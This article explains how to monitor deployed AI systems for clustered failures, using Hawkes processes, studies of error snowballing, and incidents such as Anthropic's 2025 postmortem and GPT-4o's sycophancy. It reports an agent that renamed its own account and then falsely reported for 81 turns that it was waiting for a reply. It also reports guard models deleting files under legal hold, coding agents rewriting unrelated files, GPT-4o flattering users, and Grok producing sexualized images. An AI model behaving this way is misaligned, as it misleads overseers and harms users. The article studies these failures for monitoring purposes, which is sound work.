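# Monitoring deployed AI systems for clustered or time-dependent failures

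## Failures as events in time: the background

Monitoring a deployed AI system means recording when it fails and using that record to decide whether to act. Most operators summarize the record as a rate, such as failures per month or per thousand requests. A rate leaves out the times of the failures, which matter little if failures are scattered at random but a great deal if they come in bursts. The statistical methods for analyzing bursts are older than these AI systems and come from the study of earthquakes, epidemics, financial markets and the mainframe computers of the 1960s.

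Take two invented customer-support assistants, A and B. Each logged 900 failures in a thirty-day month, which is 30 a day or 1.25 an hour. Here is one working day from each log, ten failures apiece:

| Assistant | Times of failure, 09:00 to 17:00 |
|---|---|
| A | 09:05, 09:12, 10:31, 11:02, 12:40, 12:58, 13:09, 14:50, 15:33, 16:47 |
| B | 09:50, 13:12, 13:20, 13:31, 13:36, 13:49, 13:57, 14:10, 14:31, 16:44 |

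Suppose one reviewer handles every failure and needs fifteen minutes for each. At A, nobody waits more than eight minutes. At B, three cases are waiting by 14:10, and the customer whose failure happened at that moment waits 32 minutes. After the second or third failure in twenty minutes, B's operator also has a reason to watch closely or pause the assistant, whereas A's operator learns nothing from a failure about the coming hour. B's eight failures in 79 minutes may well have the same explanation and need only one fix, while A's ten could each have a different explanation and need a separate fix.

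A failure is one output, action or decision that meets a written definition of unsafe or wrong, recorded with the time it occurred. A burst is a short window with more failures than expected at the usual rate. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could occur, such as the number of requests, agent steps or hours of driving. The history at time t is everything recorded before t.

The intensity, written λ(t), is the expected number of failures per unit of time at time t, given the history. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the expected number of events in the next Δ hours, given the history, divided by Δ, in the limit as Δ shrinks to zero. An intensity of 1.25 an hour means roughly a 2% chance of a failure in the next minute. The intensity can change whenever something new is recorded, because it depends on everything recorded so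 far.

### What the Poisson process assumes

In a Poisson process, the intensity does not depend on earlier failures. It may be constant or follow a schedule fixed in advance, such as one that is higher by day than by night. Formally, the numbers of failures in periods that do not overlap are independent of one another. If the intensity is known, twelve failures this morning do not change the forecast for the afternoon. If it is also constant, the gaps between failures are independent and follow an exponential distribution, so the expected wait for the next failure is the same after an hour without one.

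Failures that occur independently at a constant rate are still unevenly spaced. At 1.25 failures an hour, the mean gap is 48 minutes, but about one gap in five is shorter than 11 minutes. Clumps like A's three failures between 12:40 and 13:09 often occur by chance. A's daily count would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 around the mean of 30.

In 1964, Lewis published three series of 109, 186 and 255 computer failures in which the gaps between failures were not exponentially distributed and successive gaps were correlated. These data contradicted a good argument that engineers had for expecting computer failures to look Poisson. Lewis and Shedler (1977) recount the argument in *Analysis and Modelling of Point Processes in Computer Systems*. A large machine has many components that fail independently, so their pooled failures should look Poisson over any period that is short compared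 with the life of a component. The data differed because repair was imperfect. Technicians did not always find the faulty part the first time, and it caused further failures soon afterwards. By a rather crude estimate, Lewis could attribute the different failure rates of the three systems to how well people maintained them.

A deployed language model resembles those machines in both respects. Its failures come from many separate sessions, which pushes the combined total towards a Poisson process, and it has faults that remain after they first appear. A further complication is that its outputs become part of its later inputs. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model as one dependent process that unfolds over time, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and tools feed results back into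 the context.

### Why failures bunch

The simplest explanation for a burst of failures is that more people were using the system. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted language models, found a daily cycle with a trough around 6 to 8 in the morning and a peak around 3 to 4 in the afternoon. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports daily and weekly cycles on top of slower shifts. Daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked around late summer and autumn, and fell into early 2026. Requests can also arrive in bursts. For most of the production workloads in *ServeGen* (2025), the gaps between requests varied more than they would in a Poisson process, though one workload showed no burstiness over a whole day.

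An assistant that gets one answer in 200 wrong at every hour of the day would fail about once in five hours at dawn, with 40 requests an hour, and about three times an hour in mid-afternoon, with 600. The afternoon burst comes entirely from heavier traffic. Dividing failures by requests removes it, provided that requests are a fair measure of use. They may not be, since *A Year in LLM Serving* also found that similar numbers of requests can involve different amounts of work.

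A shared cause is a change, attack or condition that raises the failure rate of many sessions or agents at the same time. For example, suppose a shop's assistant looks up prices in a search index, and for one hour the index holds last season's list. Every customer who asks about a price in that hour gets a wrong answer, but no customer's wrong answer affects another's. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 high-severity incidents in cloud services that run language models and notes that such incidents can disrupt thousands of requests. Those incidents are faults in serving the models, from infrastructure to configuration, and a customer may see an error message rather than a wrong price, but here too one fault causes many failures at once.

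Other changes last longer than an hour. Xie lists model updates, evolving document collections and shifting user populations among the things that can move a deployed system into a new regime. For example, an operator might install a new model version on the 16th of the month that misreads dates written with the day first. The log then averages 20 failures a day in the first half of the month and 40 a day in the second, for 900 in all. Even if the failures within each half follow a Poisson process, a test that assumes one rate for the whole month would find clustering.

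One failure can also cause a later one, which is called triggering. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that misreads a failing test and so edits the wrong file. The edit produces misleading output, which makes the agent's next diagnosis wrong too. Similarly, a chatbot might misstate a refund period and base its next three answers on the mistake. Experiments on language models offer some evidence for this effect.

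These reasons require different models. A Poisson process can account for changing exposure, or for a change with a known date, because its rate can follow a schedule. A shared cause such as a stale index arises unpredictably, so the rate itself is random, and the model is called a doubly stochastic process, or Cox process. When failures share a cause, the early ones help predict the next hour's, so three wrong prices in ten minutes suggest that more are coming. But preventing the first wrong price would not have prevented the second, as it might have if one failure had triggered the other. Triggering requires a model in which the failures themselves change the rate.

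### The Hawkes process

The standard model of that kind is the Hawkes process, or self-exciting process, in which each event temporarily raises the intensity. Hawkes introduced it in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (1971), which included computers among the suggested applications. Hawkes and Oakes showed in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process* (1974) that it can equally be described as families of parent and offspring events. The model's first practical use, in 1973, was for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Hawkes and Chen write in *A Personal History of Hawkes Processes* (2021) that Hawkes's motive was purely mathematical, and they reject the common story that he invented the model for earthquakes.

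In its simplest form the intensity is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α·exp(−β(t − t_i)),

where the sum runs over the times t_i of all failures before t. The baseline rate μ is the rate of failures that no earlier failure triggered. Each failure lifts the intensity at once by α, and the lift then fades at rate β. The fading curve, α·exp(−βs) at s hours after a failure, is the kernel. (Readers who turn to the statistical surveys should watch the letters: Laub and colleagues write λ for the baseline and μ for the kernel.)

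Assistant B will be the running example, with μ = 0.5 an hour, α = 1.2 an hour and β = 2 an hour. On the day in the table, its intensity at 13:11 is almost exactly the baseline, since the effect of the failure at 09:50 has died away. The failure at 13:12 raises the intensity from 0.5 to 1.7 an hour. By 13:20 it has fallen to 1.42, and the second failure raises it to 2.62. After the third, at 13:31, it is 3.17, more than six times the baseline. If no more failures occurred, the excess over the baseline would halve every 21 minutes. An operator can track the intensity by storing only the current excess, reducing it as time passes and adding 1.2 at each failure. This simple update works for the exponential kernel and explains much of its popularity. Seismologists often prefer kernels that fade more slowly, because aftershocks can go on for years.

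The branching ratio n is the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers. It equals the area under the kernel, which is α/β for the exponential form. For B, n = 1.2/2 = 0.6.

The parent and offspring picture shows what follows from this number. Parent failures arrive as a Poisson process at the baseline rate μ. Every failure, whatever its own origin, then has a random number of offspring, Poisson distributed with mean n, and the kernel governs how soon they arrive. The offspring have offspring in turn. One parent at B therefore leads on average to 0.6 failures in the next generation, 0.36 in the one after, 0.216 in the one after that, and so on. Counting the parent, the mean cluster size is

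1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n) = 2.5 failures.

Parents arrive at a rate of μ = 0.5 an hour, and each accounts for an average of 1/(1 − n) = 2.5 failures, including itself, so the mean rate is μ/(1 − n) = 1.25 failures an hour. B therefore averages 30 failures a day, of which 12 are parents and 18 are offspring. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015) point out in *Hawkes Processes* that, in general, n is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered.

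The mean cluster size of 2.5 is a poor guide to what the operator will see on a given day. *Large deviations of Poisson cluster processes* (2007) treats the size of a cluster as the total number of descendants, including the founder, in a branching process with Poisson offspring, and the probabilities for B follow from that. About 55% of B's clusters contain a single failure. About 3.5% contain ten or more, which at twelve clusters a day means roughly three such clusters a week. An operator who plans for two or three failures at a time will usually be overprepared but occasionally have far too little capacity.

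Logs do not record which failures are parents and which are offspring, and describing them this way assumes that some failures trigger others. Hawkes showed in the 1971 paper that a doubly stochastic process, which has no triggering, can have the same average rate and the same correlations over time as a self-exciting one, so those statistics cannot distinguish the two.

All these formulas for averages need n below 1, and they change quickly as n approaches it. With B's baseline of 0.5 an hour held fixed:

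| Branching ratio n | Mean failures per hour | Mean cluster size | Long-run variance of counts, relative to a Poisson process with the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |

Raising n from 0.3 to 0.35 increases the mean rate by about 8%, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the rate. The last column comes from a limit theorem in the 2015 survey by Laub and colleagues, which gives the variance over long periods as 1/(1 − n)² times the Poisson value. For B, the monthly total has a standard deviation of about 75 failures, compared with 30 for a Poisson process with the same mean.

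Bursts also last longer as n grows. In Hawkes's formula for the exponential kernel, the correlation between failures fades at rate β(1 − n), more slowly than the effect of any single failure. If β stays at 2 an hour, that correlation takes 1.25 hours to fall to about a third at n = 0.6, and 5 hours at n = 0.9. Each failure's own effect still halves every 21 minutes, but the burst continues because failures trigger further failures.

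At n = 1, the expected number of descendants of a single failure is infinite, and above 1, the expected intensity grows exponentially. A real service could stay at or above n = 1 only briefly, because sessions end and someone eventually shuts it down.

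## How one error leads to the next within a conversation or agent run

Each time a customer sends assistant B a message, the software gives the language model the whole conversation so far, including the assistant's earlier replies, because the model stores nothing between turns. The model produces its next reply from that text, so its chance of an error at the tenth turn depends on what it wrote in the first nine. Replies within a conversation are therefore not independent, although replies to different customers may be close to independent.

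Suppose the shop's refund period is 14 days, but B tells a customer it is 30. That number is now part of the text from which the model produces every later reply. When the customer mentions that she bought her kettle 20 days ago, B tells her she can return it. B then calls the tool that issues return labels, and the tool's confirmation is added to the conversation. The confirmation is accurate, but it makes the refund look approved. If the service keeps notes on customers, B may also write "entitled to a refund" in her file. Her next conversation will then start from that note, without the 30-day claim that led to it.

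These later failures follow logically from the wrong number, since 20 days is less than 30. An earlier output can also act as an example. A language model learns in training to continue a text the way such texts usually continue, and a few examples in the input are often enough to set the pattern. A history full of wrong answers may therefore make the next answer worse, even on an unrelated question.

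### Wrong answers in the model's own history

The term "snowballing" for this pattern comes from an early study of ChatGPT, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No", often wrongly, and then supported the wrong answer with a false detail. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. When asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor, it said no. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false details when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 87%, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of them. Asking the models to reason before answering made wrong answers much rarer, but snowballing still occurred in the answers that remained wrong.

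Both models are long out of date, and the comparison is not clean because the new session changed the question as well as the history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment on a task that needs no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Without this rule, one slip would make every later turn count as a failure.

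Most of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Length alone could have caused this decline, since models often do worse with longer inputs. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

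Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The histories were equally long, so length cannot explain this further drop, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Making the models bigger did not help with self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

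Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate working, or "thinking", before they answer, did not become less accurate after earlier errors. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The paper claims this for recent thinking models in general, but the test with planted errors covered only Qwen3. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. Another is that the software removes the working from earlier turns, so the model calculates afresh each turn. In the working that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

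Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Prompting models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well. That remedy suits a running total, where each update needs only the last value, but it would not suit B, which still needs the first half of a customer's complaint.

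Adding numbers is very different from customer support. The researchers also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of these failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They warn that judging whether a given step in those tasks was correct is subjective.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in longer prose one by one. For the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion model, the ratio was 1.71. The larger model still made far fewer errors, because its chance of making an unsupported claim after a supported one was 29%, against 74% for the smaller model. But its errors were more clustered, so an operator cannot infer from a falling failure rate after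 an upgrade that bursts have become less of a problem.

Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Its scores were 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that followed another fabrication than on those that began a series. A monitor that relies on the model's uncertainty would therefore be worse at detecting later fabrications in a series than the first one.

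### A correct decision as a bad precedent

A correct earlier output can also lead to a later error. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. In one task, the small model, called the guard, receives ten requests to delete files. The seventh file is under a legal hold and must not be deleted. The prompt does not state this rule, so the guard must infer it from the file's record.

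The researchers compared pairs of queues that differed only in the third file. In one queue it was an ordinary file. In the other it was a look-alike, a file with the same kind of legal-hold marking but with a notice that the hold had ended, so deleting it was correct. Two further tasks, on refunds and software packages, had the same structure. Four of the 13 models show the range of results:

| Model | Violations with an ordinary third item | Violations with a look-alike |
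|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 84 of 1,536 | 813 of 1,536 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 of 192 | 45 of 192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 1,536 | 17 of 1,536 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 1,536 | 4 of 1,536 |

Violations rose in all 13 models, though the rise was not statistically significant at the 5% level for Seed-OSS-36B and Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers report each model at the sampling setting where the effect was largest, which somewhat biases the results toward the hypothesis. But in the worst case, violations rose from 5% to 53%, which is a large increase even allowing for that bias.

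To see what the guard was reacting to, the researchers took sessions where it had deleted the look-alike and changed that one action in the record to "skip", leaving the file and the notice about its hold unchanged. The guard then became more likely to skip the restricted file too. The same edit at an ordinary file changed the skip rate only about a fifth as much. Writing the current status next to every item removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested. The guard seems to have repeated its action from one item on the next similar one without checking the second item's status.

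The main runs had thinking switched off, so they don't show whether reasoning would protect these models as it protected Qwen3 in the running-total task. A smaller test suggests it may not. Four models with thinking on handled requests from phone customers, and all four broke a rule about lifting suspensions more often just after correctly lifting a similar suspension.

The event that leads to the failure here is not itself a failure, so this is not triggering in the sense of the previous section. A log that holds only failures would contain one isolated violation. An auditor who searches the session for the first wrong step would find the violation but no explanation for it.

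### Errors that outlast the conversation

Starting a new session can stop a series of errors only if the agent has changed nothing outside the conversation. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) had coding agents fix 304 bugs from real Python projects, working in order through 100 chains of related bugs. In one condition, the researchers installed the official fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent started on the next. In another, the agent worked on code containing its own earlier fixes, but started a new conversation for each bug.

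Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, the agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from official code and 36.5% when they started from their own. They did worse on their own code in all 21 combinations of model and context management. When they also kept the conversation from one bug to the next, they fixed 36.9%, so the drop came from the code, and keeping the conversation did not lower the average further.

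In one chain, an agent fixed a bug but also rewrote three unrelated files. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed. In another chain, an agent changed the two files named in the bug report but left out three supporting changes that later tests relied on. A reviewer who checked only whether the reported bug was gone might have passed either fix.

An agent can also carry a mistaken assumption forward by not testing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Depending on the definition of failure, a log could record this as one failure, two, or more than eighty.

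### Why multiplying step accuracies goes wrong

A common estimate for long tasks ignores these effects. It assumes that steps are independent, that each succeeds with probability p, and that any error ruins the task, so a task of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps (0.99^69 is 0.4998). In general, it falls to one half or below at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, rounded up, which is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy. Sinha and colleagues derive this formula to show that small gains in step accuracy can allow much longer tasks, and they state that its assumptions are a simplification.

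An operator who measures p on short tasks will overestimate success on long ones if accuracy falls as errors build up. Qwen3-32B got the first turn right almost every time, yet its success rate over the whole task fell to 50% within 15 turns. Under the formula, that would require a constant accuracy per turn of about 95.5% or less.

An operator who instead takes p from the average over all the steps in long runs can make the opposite mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 agent runs, most of them from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For software engineering and computer use they had a label for every step, correct or incorrect. They define the stickiness ratio as the probability that a step is wrong when the previous step was wrong, divided by the same probability when the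 previous step was correct. For independent steps with one common error rate it would be 1. They report it for each domain rather than for each model:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Stickiness ratio | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Overall share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Chance of 30 correct steps, if steps were independent | 23% | 3% |
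| Chance of 30 correct steps, given the stickiness | 40% | 20% |

The last three rows follow from the first two if the chance of an error depends only on the previous step. In software engineering, the average error rate is 4.8%, so if errors were independent, the chance of a 30-step run with no errors would be 0.952^30, or 23%. But after a step without an error, the chance of an error at the next step is 3.0%, which raises the chance of an error-free run to 0.97^30, or 40%. The total number of errors is the same in both calculations, but when errors cluster, more runs have none and the remaining runs have more errors each.

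The same numbers fit the branching model from the previous section, with steps in place of hours. In software engineering, the next step's risk of error is 37 percentage points higher after a wrong step. If triggering explained the whole difference, the branching ratio n would be 0.37, and the average cluster would contain 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.6, errors. For computer use, n would be 0.53 and the average cluster would contain about 2.1 errors.

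The formula can be checked against real outcomes in the bug-fixing chains, which averaged 3.04 bugs. When the researchers reset the code to the official version before each bug, the formula predicts that agents would complete 0.589^3.04 of the chains, or 20%, and they completed 20.0%. When agents continued from their own code, it predicts about 5%, far below the 17.0% they completed. Agents working from their own code fixed far fewer bugs but completed almost as many chains, because the extra failures fell mostly in chains that would have failed anyway.

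### Recovery and errors that fade

The formula also assumes that every error makes a run fail. Of the 2,518 runs in Rahman and colleagues' paper, 343 succeeded despite a marked mistake, and 44% of the successful software-engineering runs contained one. Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, which the paper counts as recovery. The recovery rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use.

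The researchers attribute the gap to feedback. A coding agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked, whereas a terminal often gives neither signal. Agents recovered at nearly the same rate whether or not their reasoning acknowledged the mistake. The rate was 76% either way in software engineering, and 18% versus 16% in computer use. The paper calls its recovery findings "directional" because they rest on smaller samples, and models judged whether an agent had noticed its mistake. If the finding holds up, an agent's admission of an error is poor evidence that it has recovered or will recover.

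Wang and colleagues found a similar failure to act on evidence of errors when they used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Because the study included only failed runs, its figures cannot show how often agents recover in general.

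*SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early coding agent, reports that an attempted code edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance once the first attempt had failed. These figures imply that about 78% of edits worked the first time. If every attempt had the same 78% chance, the agent would have recovered from at least 78% of first failures. Either the failed attempt made the next ones harder, or the edits that failed were harder to begin with.

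Agents repair some errors soon after making them. *MASIF* (2026) classifies how multi-agent systems absorbed errors during a run. In 20.3% of cases, or 619 errors, the agent that made the error fixed it in the same turn or the next. But 585 of those repairs were in runs that eventually failed, so a local repair does not guarantee a good outcome.

The best evidence that errors can fade comes from *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), in which Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 500 chains of agents. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score, where lower is better, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, whereas snowballing would have raised it. Factual accuracy also slipped slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents did not simply replace false statements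 with true ones. They may have removed or softened doubtful claims and lost some accurate ones in the process.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 errors at the first stage of a chain of four agents that wrote financial analyses. A GPT-4o checker detected 72.0% of them there but only 50.9% at the last stage, and 23.7% survived undetected into the final output. By then a wrong figure had gone into a calculation, the calculation into a paragraph, and the paragraph into an approved conclusion. Checks at each handoff let 16.2% of the errors through, whereas the same kind of check at the end let through 58.4%.

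The two results are compatible if the agents' jobs explain the difference. In the question-answering chains, every agent could reread the original question and revise the answer. In the financial chain, each agent built on the previous one's output, and the original error became harder to see. Assistant B's refund mistake looks more like the financial case, because nobody is asking about the refund period by the time B issues the return label.

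### Which findings are causal

Only experiments that change the history, or whatever else the agent inherits, can show that an earlier output affects a later one. The studies differ in what they changed:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | The share of wrong answers in a history of fixed length | Earlier errors cause later ones, on a simple task and without thinking |
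| Tian and colleagues | One earlier item, or the guard's action on it | A correct decision can cause a later violation |
| Jin and colleagues | The code from which the agent starts | An agent's own earlier fixes cause some of its later failures |
| Singh and Pawar | Errors planted at the first stage | Errors survive and become harder to detect |
| Chakrabarti | The model's word choice after a divergence from a stronger model | Many later fabrications are avoidable |
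| Rahman and colleagues; *SWE-agent* | Nothing | Errors tend to occur together |

In Chakrabarti's intervention, a stronger model steered the weaker model's choice of words, which cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. But the intervention left the first error in place, so it doesn't show what the weaker model would have written if the earlier claim had been right. We would need to know that to conclude that the first error caused later ones.

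The stickiness ratio is the most striking number in this group and the easiest to misread. Suppose that nine runs in ten are on easy tasks, where 1% of steps are wrong, and one in ten is on a hard task, where 40% are wrong. Suppose also that no step has any effect on another and that all runs are equally long. Pooled together, a step is wrong 33% of the time after a wrong step and 3.5% of the time after a correct one. That is a stickiness ratio of about 9.5 with no triggering at all. (The same kind of mixture can make the hazard appear to fall over a long task, because the hard runs fail early.)

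Real runs differ in difficulty, which must account for part of the 13.7, but the published figures do not show how much. Researchers could use the labelled runs to find out. They would replace a wrong step with a correct one, let the agent continue from there, and compare the results with a continuation from the original step, much as Tian and colleagues did with the guard's decisions.

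## How failures arrive together across many users and agents

Assistant B talks to each customer separately, but its failures can still coincide. Suppose the operator edits B's standing instructions at 13:00 and enters a refund period of 30 days where the policy says 14. Every customer who asks about refunds that afternoon gets a wrong answer. The edit is a shared cause, like the search index with last season's prices.

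Now suppose the instructions are right, but B saves a summary of each finished case and searches these summaries when a later customer asks something similar. At 13:12 B gets the refund period wrong and saves the mistake in its summary. At 13:20 it finds that summary, repeats the mistake to another customer and saves a second wrong summary. Here B's failure with one customer causes its failure with another. Failures can also spread through messages between agents, through a tool that several agents use, or through people who copy what they see others do.

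B's log could look the same in both cases, but the repairs differ. In the first case, correcting the instructions ends the burst at once. In the second, the operator has to find and delete every summary that repeats the error, because any one of them can start the burst again.

### Faults and updates that reach many sessions

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes shared causes of failure in unusual detail. In August and September 2025, three faults in the company's servers and software lowered the quality of answers from Claude, its family of language models.

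The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers set up for very long inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, thirty days after the fault began, and the fix reached the last platform on September 18.

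By then two other faults had started and ended. A wrong setting deployed on August 25 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code, until Anthropic reversed it on September 2. New code for choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), deployed around August 25, exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic withdrew that code for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12.

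A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Coding agents make many requests, and if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a user who makes 45 independent requests has a 30% chance that at least one will be misrouted.

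The requests were not independent, because the routing was "sticky" and follow-ups to a misrouted request usually went to the same wrong server. For example, suppose each session had 20 requests and 0.8% of all requests were misrouted. If the software chose a server independently for each request, about 15% of sessions would include a misrouted request, and most of those would include only one. If it kept each session on the first server it chose, 0.8% of sessions would have all 20 requests misrouted and the rest would have none. The overall share of misrouted requests is the same, but the second pattern leaves a few users with a service that hardly works. It would also produce a high stickiness ratio even though no failure triggers another, as a mix of easy and hard tasks can.

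Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the jump with that day's traffic change. The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random, inconsistent degradation. The first notice in Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), is from September 9, five weeks after the routing fault began.

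Something similar happened to the same company the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in its coding products:

| Change | Start (2026) | End (2026) | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | Those left on the default setting |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | March 26 | April 10 | Those that had once been idle for over an hour |
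| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | Coding sessions on three models |

Again, the complaints at first resembled normal feedback, and the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A shared cause need not produce a sudden jump in the log. The bug in the second row had a single start date, but each session went wrong only after it had been idle for an hour, so the failures would have been scattered over the following hours and days. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the company found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set.

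OpenAI recognized a shared cause much faster in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full reversal came roughly five days after the first release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The company did not give the share of replies that were sycophantic, so the number of failures is unknown.

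The warning signs before release were weak. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

One change in the update was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal probably amplified the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. That preference would also distort a failure log built from complaints. Users can tell that an answer is broken when Thai characters appear in the middle of an English sentence, but they may click thumbs-up when told that a reckless plan is brilliant. User reports were Anthropic's best evidence in 2025, but an operator could not rely on them as much to detect sycophancy.

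### Misuse that people copy

A burst can also begin with the users. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X that edits pictures on request. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and interest surged on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the nine days from December 31, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used a broader definition that included men and children, and estimated 65%, or about three million images, over eleven days.

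The most repeated figures for this wave include 6,700 images an hour. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, present it as the peak rate of non-consensual images. But The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports it as the researcher Genevieve Oh's average for "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. The estimate of 1.8 million in nine days averages more than 8,000 an hour. The two counts used different methods, so they are hard to compare, but 6,700 was probably not the peak.

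Dividing failures by exposure could have hidden the harm in this wave. Conger and colleagues classified images only from January 1 to 7, so it is unclear from their figures whether the sexualized share also rose after Musk's post. If the share was already around 41%, the failure rate per image stayed flat while the number of people harmed grew about fourteenfold, and an operator who tracked only the rate would have seen nothing unusual. B's operator would also need to know both the count and the rate, because every failure harms someone.

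Outsiders noticed within days. One woman told reporters that she found altered pictures of herself on New Year's Day and never got a reply after she and her friends reported them to X. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by January 3 the Grok account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its operator knew, but by then the story was in the international press. X limited image creation to paying users on January 8 and, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, restricted the feature further on January 14. The delay here came after the failures were known, whereas much of the delay at Anthropic came from not recognizing the failures.

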